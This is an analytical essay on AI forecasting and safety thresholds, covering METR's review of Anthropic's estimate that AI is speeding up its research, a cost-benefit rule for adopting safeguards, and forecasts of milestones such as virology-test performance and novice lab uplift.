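METR's most important objection is to what Anthropic was trying to rule out, because AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. For example, it could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction. Even a perfect survey about whether AI can replace researchers could miss this. The median staff estimate was a 100 percent increase in their own productivity, but that doesn't settle the matter either. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, explains that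 even a fourfold increase in individual productivity need not double the pace of progress.

METR agreed, based on evidence from outside the report, that the risk was very low. Its own tests had shown limits to the model's abilities, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. This evidence is stronger than the survey, but much of it became available only after release, too late for a company to use in deciding whether to release a model.

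Anthropic's recorded response was limited. METR prepared an updated review, expecting Anthropic to correct the account of the missing answer and specify that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools. Those changes would fix two presentation errors but not address the main objections. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but allowed it without redactions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic itself saw signs that its models' ability to carry out automated research was accelerating. That makes METR's objection about partial automation look well founded.

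### When is a crossing likely enough to act on?

A company can estimate the probability of a crossing and compare the cost of acting with the expected loss from waiting, rather than ask for proof in either direction. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards, L the loss if the company ignores a real crossing, and e the share of that loss that the safeguards prevent.

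If the company acts, it pays for the safeguards and still risks the part of the loss that they don't prevent:

Expected cost of acting = C + p × (1 − e) × L

If it does nothing, it risks the whole loss:

Expected cost of not acting = p × L

Acting is cheaper when C is less than p × e × L, which gives the rule:

Act when p > C ÷ (e × L)

Suppose the safeguards cost 1 unit, a real crossing would cause a loss of 20, and the safeguards would prevent half of that loss. They are then worth adopting when the probability of a crossing is above 1 ÷ (0.5 × 20), or 10 percent. At a probability of 25 percent, the expected loss is 3.5 with the safeguards, including what they cost, and 5 without them. A company that waited until it was 95 percent sure would act far too late. At a probability of 1 percent, the safeguards would cost ten times as much as they could be expected to save.

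Anthropic's survey was of little use for this decision because an answer of "below 50 percent" doesn't show whether the probability is above or below the 10 percent cutoff. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 percent" or letting people give any percentage, and either change would help.

Safeguards that prevent more of the loss lower the cutoff. If they prevented only a tenth of it, the company should wait until the probability reaches 50 percent, and it would do better to look for more effective safeguards. Cheaper measures are justified at lower probabilities. A measure that costs 0.1 and prevents a fifth of the loss is worth taking at a probability of 2.5 percent, so a company can respond in stages as the evidence grows.

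### Where the rule can go wrong

The rule assumes that the people who decide also bear the loss. If a company would bear only a tenth of the loss in the example, its L falls from 20 to 2 and its cutoff rises to 100 percent. It would never find the safeguards worth adopting, even though society would want them at 10 percent. This is a strong argument for letting a regulator set the cutoff.

The inputs are also uncertain. If the loss is equally likely to be 10 or 100, the average is 55 and the cutoff is about 4 percent. A small chance of an extreme loss can therefore matter more than the most likely outcome. If risk estimates are as unreliable as Koessler and colleagues warn, the rule is more useful for showing that a demand for proof is unreasonable than for choosing between 8 and 12 percent.

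A company can often run another test before it decides. In the example, acting and doing nothing both have an expected cost of 2 when the probability of a crossing is 10 percent. A perfect test would reduce the expected cost to 1.1, because the company would buy safeguards only if the crossing were real. The test would therefore be worth up to 0.9, almost as much as the safeguards cost. Real tests are less accurate. Delay can also be dangerous if the model is already in use, so the company may need temporary safeguards while it continues testing.

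Repeated false alarms are a bigger problem. If a company acts every time the probability is exactly 10 percent, and its estimates are accurate, nine out of ten alarms will be false. People may stop taking the warnings seriously or resist the next set of safeguards. If each false alarm adds a cost F, the rule becomes:

Act when p > (C + F) ÷ (e × L + F)

The cutoff in the example rises from 10 percent to about 18 percent if F is 1, and to 40 percent if F is 5. A company can keep F low by publishing its probability with each alarm, so that nobody mistakes a 10 percent chance for a confident claim.

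Some false alarms are also less wasteful than they look. If a model is likely to cross the threshold within a year anyway, the alarm only makes the company build the safeguards earlier. If having them early costs 0.2 instead of 1, and false alarms do no other harm, the cutoff falls to 2 percent. This applies to lasting improvements such as better security, but not to delaying a product or stopping a training run, because the company bears those costs again with every alarm.

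## How often do milestones arrive before forecasters expect them?

AI has often reached milestones on tests earlier than forecasters expected. Forecasts about AI's effects outside tests have a more mixed record, and some were far too optimistic. In the best-documented case, a model passed a virology test years early, but in a later laboratory trial, similar models made little measurable difference to what novices could do.

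### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in laboratory experiments. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 expert virologists helped develop it, often using problems from their own work. They tried to write questions that people could not easily answer with a web search.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Its paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

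*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the researchers measured the virologists' scores only after collecting the forecasts, so participants were predicting when AI would reach a level nobody had yet measured. Some may have misjudged how hard the test is for people rather than how fast AI was improving. Someone who assumed that a top team would answer nearly everything correctly would have expected AI to take many more years to match it.

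Earlier models had already outscored most virologists on questions from the virologists' own specialties. GPT-4o did better than 53 percent of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet better than 75 percent, o1 better than 89 percent and o3 better than 95 percent.

The institute also asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched the top team on the virology test in early 2026.

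In a separate scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if leading models stayed closed and were protected against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. The 0.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the virology test, because the experts were considering a different capability.

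The experts' median risk estimate was, oddly, higher for a good test score than for half of non-experts actually making a virus. They may have assumed that a model with a top score would have other dangerous abilities too. Still, small differences between such estimates deserve little weight.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

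The tasks imitated making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Staff gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. This design resembles the limit eval Karnofsky proposed, in which novices attempt safe versions of the hardest steps.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). If models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about three times in four (P = 0.759).

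Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so models may have reduced novices' chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

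The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence against a very large gain from the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence against a modest one.

### Why passing the test is not the same as raising the danger

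The virology test measures whether a model can answer a question written by an expert. A novice in a laboratory must work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and do the work by hand. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded a picture for analysis, and participants who used the models more did no better in the cell-growing task.

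Models have helped novices much more on computer-based tasks. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with limited biology training could perform at or above expert level with a model's help. Together, the two studies suggest that much of the benefit disappears when people have to do physical work, though the participants and tasks also differed.

Even success in the laboratory trial would not have shown that a novice could start an epidemic. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the steps separately rather than as one project. A real attack would also require someone who wants to cause mass harm and can obtain the materials.

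AI Frontiers argues that public models with expert-level skills increase the risk by orders of magnitude, because they give hundreds of millions of people access to knowledge that only a few hundred top virologists previously had. The trial by Hong and colleagues undermines the assumption that access to such a model gives a novice an expert's skill. But it did not test how much models help trained biologists, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for newer models.

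Forecasters had expected the models to be much more useful in the trial than they were. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results came out. The median forecast was that 27 percent of people with models and 12 percent of people without them would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, at 40 and 30 percent, and superforecasters were closest, at 16 and 8 percent.

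Before they saw the results, these forecasters put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent. By then o3 had passed the test that experts in the earlier study had linked to a risk of 1.5 percent. The two groups were different, and the second survey also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, but forecasters seem to have reacted much less to a model passing the test than to imagining that one would. When 65 people in the second group answered again after learning the results, their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They would have raised it to 0.7 percent if a future trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with models and 5 percent without.

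### Forecasts scored against outcomes

The virology case is only one crossing, so we need a larger set of forecasts to judge how often milestones arrive early. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity and related trends. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The table gives the probabilities participants assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

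| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions. These errors amount to one or two independent mistakes, because anyone who expected slow progress in general would have been wrong on all four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but that would be the chance of all four outcomes only if the questions were unrelated.

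In a larger survey, the website AI Digest asked 421 people around the start of 2025 what would happen by the end of that year. Epoch AI helped analyse the results. The respondents were unusual in that half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes forecasts of the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast of 33 percent soon after the survey closed in December 2025.

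That result is imprecise because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 therefore solved five, and one more or one fewer would have changed its score by almost seven points. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a higher figure of 53 percent by the end of 2025. Both figures are well above the forecast.

The next table combines these surveys with two further LEAP results from Todd and the forecasts for the novice trial.

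| Forecasters and date | Question | Typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, around the start of 2025 | RE-Bench (AI research tasks), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Same survey | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Same survey | Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Same survey | OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
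| Same survey | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Same survey | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Same survey | Americans who call technology the country's main problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.6% |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| LEAP panel, mid-2025 or later | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
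| LEAP panel, mid-2025 or later | Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| 77 forecasters, 2025 | Novices completing the core laboratory tasks with models | 27% | 5.2% |

Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, reports that he underestimated progress on FrontierMath. In August 2025, he expected the best score to be 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but the best score had reached 94 percent by September 2026. His forecast of a 6-hour time horizon at 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026 seems on track.

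The largest forecasting error may be in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026. If mathematicians confirm the proof, the forecast was about 28 years too late.

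Whether a crossing counts as early sometimes depends on whose forecast is used. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that when asked how soon AI would match the best human forecasters, the statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by the summer of 2026. That was much earlier than Silver forecast and about when Cowen expected it.

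### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasters have overestimated AI progress even on tests. The Epoch analyst who wrote up the AI Digest survey had expected the best FrontierMath score to pass 50 percent in 2025, and thought 75 percent was a reasonable forecast. The best score at the end of the year was 40.7 percent. He thinks he read too much into OpenAI's o3, which raised the best score from 2 to about 25 percent within a month of the benchmark's release. Other respondents overreacted less, with their median forecast moving from about 30 percent too low before o3 to about 10 percent too high afterwards.

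AI company leaders have also been somewhat too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they say something will happen in six months, it's better to expect it in six to 18 months. The *AI 2027* scenario was too fast as well. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to 75 percent.

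Forecasts about society have been less reliable than forecasts about technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions Kokotajlo published in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents, but he also expected a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. The propaganda was milder than he feared, and the split did not happen.

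Forecasters have also moved their forecasts later after seeing evidence. After the novice trial, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected that only 7 percent of people with models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Those numbers could now be too low, since the forecasters were reacting to a single trial of models from mid-2025.

Business use of AI has mostly grown faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue is a good measure of what customers will pay, but not of how much more they produce. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

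### Is it bias or selection?

A list of early crossings can exaggerate how often milestones arrive sooner than forecast, because an early crossing can be scored as soon as it happens, but a late one can't be scored until the forecast date has passed. Suppose forecasters give ten milestones a median date of 2030, and five will arrive before then and five after. By the end of 2026, perhaps two have arrived, both early, and the other eight have no result yet. Someone who scored only those two would conclude that the forecasters' dates were always too late, even though half of the ten milestones will arrive after 2030.

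This problem may affect both the virology forecast and the 2054 forecast for mathematics. Questions with a fixed end date avoid it, because they are scored on that date whether the result is low or high. The AI Digest survey used such questions, so it is better evidence than a collection of famous surprises. Of its seven numerical forecasts, three were clearly too low, two were almost exactly right and two were too high. The LEAP forecasts for the end of 2026 aren't yet as useful, because results that have already beaten them can be scored now, but most shortfalls can't be scored until the year ends.

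Some AI Digest respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of about 81 percent of these ranges did, so the respondents were well calibrated even though they missed individual results. They were least accurate on revenue, a real-world measure, where only 58 percent of the ranges contained the answer.

Memory adds to the effect, because people write more about surprises than about forecasts that came true. One such surprise is the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues had given a less than 4 percent chance. A forecaster who makes 25 unrelated predictions at 4 percent should expect one of those events to happen, so a single surprise doesn't prove that a model is badly wrong. It is stronger evidence when the prediction was about the model's central quantity, as it was here.

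Another reason benchmarks saturate quickly is that researchers usually design them to be hard for current models but such that later models might pass, and companies then work to improve their scores. Forecasters who expected these benchmarks to last still made a mistake, because they could have allowed for this by checking how quickly earlier ones had saturated.

Selection therefore explains only part of the record. The superforecasters of 2022 greatly underestimated AI progress on fixed questions. General doubt about technology cannot be the reason, because the tournament's participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

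Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated small gains on hard tests. On the S-shaped curve used for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents almost as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

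Forecasters would have avoided the first mistake by following the recent trend. Across all the scored questions in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no sign that it beat the rule. The recent trend is therefore a sensible starting point for predicting a test score. It is a weaker guide to harm, because the novice trial is one of the few direct measurements and a single result can't establish a trend.

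## What does an early crossing say about the pace of later progress?

When a model crosses a threshold early, forecasters have to decide whether to move their later dates forward too. That depends on why the crossing came early. There are at least five possible reasons:

- The forecast was poor. Forecasters may have overlooked a trend that was already visible. They should then go back to that trend, but progress itself has not sped up.
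- The test was easier than they thought, as may have happened with the virology test. An early pass is then weak evidence about harder tests.
- Progress jumped once, perhaps because a company did an unusually large training run, and then returned to its old pace.
- Progress became faster and has stayed faster.
- The measurement was wrong, and no model has crossed the threshold.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Forecasters can use data they already have, such as older scores on similar tests, to check for a poor forecast or an easy test. It is harder to distinguish between a jump, a faster trend and a measurement error, and the three lead to very different dates for later crossings.

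### A jump, a faster trend or a mistake

Suppose forecasters expect the best model to have a 50% time horizon of 8 hours today, doubling every 7 months, but testers report 16 hours. The forecasters want to know when a model will reach 167 hours, about a working month. They can calculate it like this:

Months needed = doubling time × log₂(167 ÷ today's horizon)

Going from 16 to 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings.

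| What happened | True horizon today | Doubling time | Months until 167 hours | Horizon after 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 8 hours | 7 months | 30.7 | 18 hours |
| One-off jump | 16 hours | 7 months | 23.7 | 35 hours |
| Faster trend | 16 hours | 4 months | 13.5 | 64 hours |

A one-off gain of one doubling brings every later date forward by one doubling time, here 7 months. With a faster trend, the dates for more distant targets move forward by more. If the doubling time is 4 months instead of 7, a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, is reached about 21 months sooner.

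On the day of the crossing, testers can't tell a jump from a faster trend, because the model's horizon is 16 hours either way. Eight months later, the horizons expected in the two cases would differ by almost a factor of two. That is still within the margin of error for a single model, so testers would need results from several models. They can check for a measurement error immediately by running the model on new tasks of similar length.

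### How far should one crossing move a forecast?

Forecasters rarely know which explanation for an early crossing is right, but they can give each one a probability and use Bayes' rule to update it when they get new evidence. They multiply each explanation's probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100 percent.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI progress is slow, a 35 percent chance that it is middling and a 15 percent chance that it is fast. The chance of a crossing by now is 5 percent if progress is slow, 25 percent if it is middling and 70 percent if it is fast. Multiplying the two probabilities for each case gives 2.5, 8.75 and 10.5 percent, which add up to 21.75 percent. After the crossing, the probability that progress is slow falls from 50 percent to 2.5 ÷ 21.75, or about 11.5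 percent.

| World | Before the crossing | Chance of a crossing by now | After a certain crossing | After a crossing reported by an unreliable test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50% | 5% | 11.5% | 24.5% |
| Middle | 35% | 25% | 40% | 38.5% |
| Fast | 15% | 70% | 48% | 37% |

The last column assumes that the test reports 10 percent of non-crossings as crossings. In the slow world, the chance of a reported crossing is then 5 percent plus a tenth of the other 95 percent, or 14.5 percent. Most reported crossings in that world would be false, so a report is much weaker evidence against the slow world. If a second test also found a crossing, the probability of the slow world would fall to about 13 percent, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. If both tests contained the same broken tasks, the second would add little evidence.

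Even a large change in these probabilities may not move the average date much. If the doubling time is 7 months in the slow world, 5.5 in the middle one and 4 in the fast one, the average time to get from 16 to 167 hours falls from 20.4 months to 16.7 after a certain crossing, or to 18.0 after an uncertain one. For planners, the more important change is in the chance of getting there in about 13 or 14 months, which rises from 15 percent to between 37 and 48 percent.

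### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 is harder to interpret than a single test score because METR had to estimate a change in pace and then work out what caused it. METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

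According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic showed METR the benchmark scores of its internal models, records of how efficiently its training methods used compute, and figures on headcount, training compute, code output and spending on AI agents. It also shared staff surveys and its own analyses of the speed-up. In a few cases, it withheld information it considered too sensitive.

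METR worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its estimate therefore depends on Anthropic's own test results for those models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR got the ratio of 1.9 by comparing how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025. It could put released and unreleased models on the same timeline by using the date when each became available to most Anthropic employees.

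Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old rate, so it made in 12 months the progress that would previously have taken about 23. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year's benchmark progress about equalled that of October 2023 to October 2025. Anthropic was therefore roughly 11 months ahead of its old trend in October 2026. In October 2027, it will still be about 11 months ahead if this lead came from a one-off jump, or about 22 months ahead if the faster trend continues.

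### What the unreleased models add

The case for a lasting change depends heavily on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express lists three of them. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October.

If only released models are counted, a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview could explain much of the change. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that when METR included the newer data, its estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported in Claude Haiku 5.5's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safety. Brinsa adds that the newer models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-off jump.

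Outsiders who follow only public releases could be months late in noticing a change of pace, because an internal model can already be helping to build its successor while the public is still using an older one. They may also underestimate what the same model can contribute inside a company, where it may run with far more compute. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by the AI forecaster Peter Wildeford that companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do, though that figure is a loose guess.

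Still, a few models over several months are not many data points for a trend. If the next two internal models improved at the old rate, a jump would again be the simpler explanation.

### How sensitive is the estimate?

The 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out some important uncertainty. It allows for error in each model's score but, as Brinsa points out, not for the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. An assumption that stretches the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster.

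The estimated ratio also falls to 1.4, well below Anthropic's threshold, when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, so comparing it with them could hide some of its progress.

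METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the people who worked on the project shared this view. METR based the judgement on AECI and also on evidence that Anthropic later redacted.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

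A faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by increasing its training compute more quickly than before. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor, and that staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration under way by October 2026.

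Some people have described AI as doubling the pace at Anthropic, but that attributes all of the acceleration to AI. If AI causes 80 percent of the extra speed, its contribution is:

AI-attributable factor = 1 + 0.8 × (overall factor − 1)

With an overall factor of 1.9, this gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. The table applies the same share to METR's other figures.

| Estimate | Overall factor | AI-attributable factor |
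|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the alternative analyses | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Bottom of the 95% interval | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Top of the 95% interval | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The calculation mixes two periods. The 80 percent refers to the acceleration in October 2026, while the 1.9 is an average since October 2025, when AI contributed less. AI's average contribution over the year was therefore probably below 1.7, and its contribution at the end may have been higher.

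In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave much larger figures for their own work, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, that was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and one person's productivity differs from the pace of a whole company.

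An example with invented figures shows how both numbers could be right. Suppose a research cycle takes 10 days. People spend 5.5 of those days writing code and analysing results, and the experiment runs on computers for the other 4.5. If AI makes the people's part 12 times faster, the cycle falls to just under 5 days and the pace roughly doubles. Even if AI did that part instantly, the cycle would still take 4.5 days, so the pace could never exceed about 2.2 times the original.

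Real research is more flexible, because people can choose better experiments or use the same computers more efficiently. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more ideas. This could plausibly speed up progress, but only if some of the extra experiments lead to better models.

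Kwa (2026), who works at METR, used Anthropic's code output to estimate how much coding agents raise a researcher's total output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that each line was as useful as before and applied standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. But others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and if AI writes longer or less useful code, the eightfold increase is a poor basis for the estimate. Kwa also notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

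A wider survey gives lower figures than the Slack polls. METR (2026) reports median estimates that AI tools multiplied the value of participants' work by between 1.4 and 2, and their speed by 3. Participants put the increase in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. These figures are also self-reported, and METR gives reasons to doubt their size. But they suggest that people report larger gains in speed than in value, which is another reason to discount the twelvefold figure.

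### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

According to Cotra, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the overall pace of progress, with AI as a plausible cause, so the figure to compare with it is the overall factor of 1.9 or 2. If only AI's contribution counted, the factor of 1.7 attributable to AI would fall short. If AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase in pace, the overall factor would have to reach 2.25 for AI's contribution alone to meet the threshold.

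The choice of baseline could also change the ratio. METR used Anthropic's average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. A German translation of METR's summary, uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's warning that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained rate was a fifth higher than METR's baseline, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. But AI was already helping somewhat in 2025, and if that raised the baseline, the true ratio is higher than METR's figure.

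Anthropic's threshold is easier to meet because an expected doubling of the pace also counts, and METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. If 1.9 is the middle estimate and the error above it follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies a chance of about 40 percent that the true ratio is above 2. That is far from proof, but it is well above the 10 percent at which the earlier example of costs and losses favoured acting.

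Cotra's view that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold is therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence. Others could still disagree, because assuming a faster baseline or using the all-developer estimate of 1.4 would put the company below the threshold.

Anthropic had been close to this conclusion for months, but its public and private reports gave different impressions. Brinsa quotes the public August report, in which Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

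Calling 1.97 less than 2 may have been accurate, but "about 2" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Anthropic's later system cards gave lower figures than the private August report. Mowshowitz puts the estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 at no less than 1.5, and the estimate for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. Neither rules out 2, because the first was only a lower limit and the second excluded the newest internal models.

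Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised to publish the company's analysis in the coming weeks, including where Anthropic stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. That analysis would be most useful if it included the baseline Anthropic uses and enough data for others to recalculate the ratio.

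### The case for doubt

Sceptics can accept that the AECI scores rose faster and still argue that the scores have become a worse guide to useful work. Naam objects to benchmark time horizons on the grounds that companies' internal data show much slower growth on real tasks, and the same objection applies here. Tasks with clear answers are easier to train on and to test. If Anthropic improved mainly at those, it could double its benchmark progress while its research ability grew much more slowly. Part of the apparent acceleration would then come from better training for tests.

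METR accepts some of this objection. It lists the index's focus on verifiable tasks as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. Bot Mutiny also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. But METR found signs that AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, too. Naam's strongest data come from OpenAI, so they can't show that the same thing happened at Anthropic. But they are a good reason to measure finished research as well as test scores.

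Before METR began, there were also reasons to doubt a large speed-up. In spring 2026, Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but "probably not enough to cause a large acceleration in progress." Revenue at the leading companies was growing fast, but this was weak evidence of a general change because the growth came largely from Anthropic, which had been catching up with OpenAI. METR would have been surprised by a clear acceleration. According to its translated summary, each further gain is harder to find and progress depends on more computing power, so a company would have to increase its other inputs considerably to go faster.

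A forecaster who accepts that argument should start with a low probability for a speed-up and ask for strong evidence. METR's conclusion is somewhat more credible because METR had expected otherwise. Greenblatt, too, had forecast a much smaller effect for the year. But flawed data can mislead even someone who expected a low figure, and METR got nearly all its data from one company.

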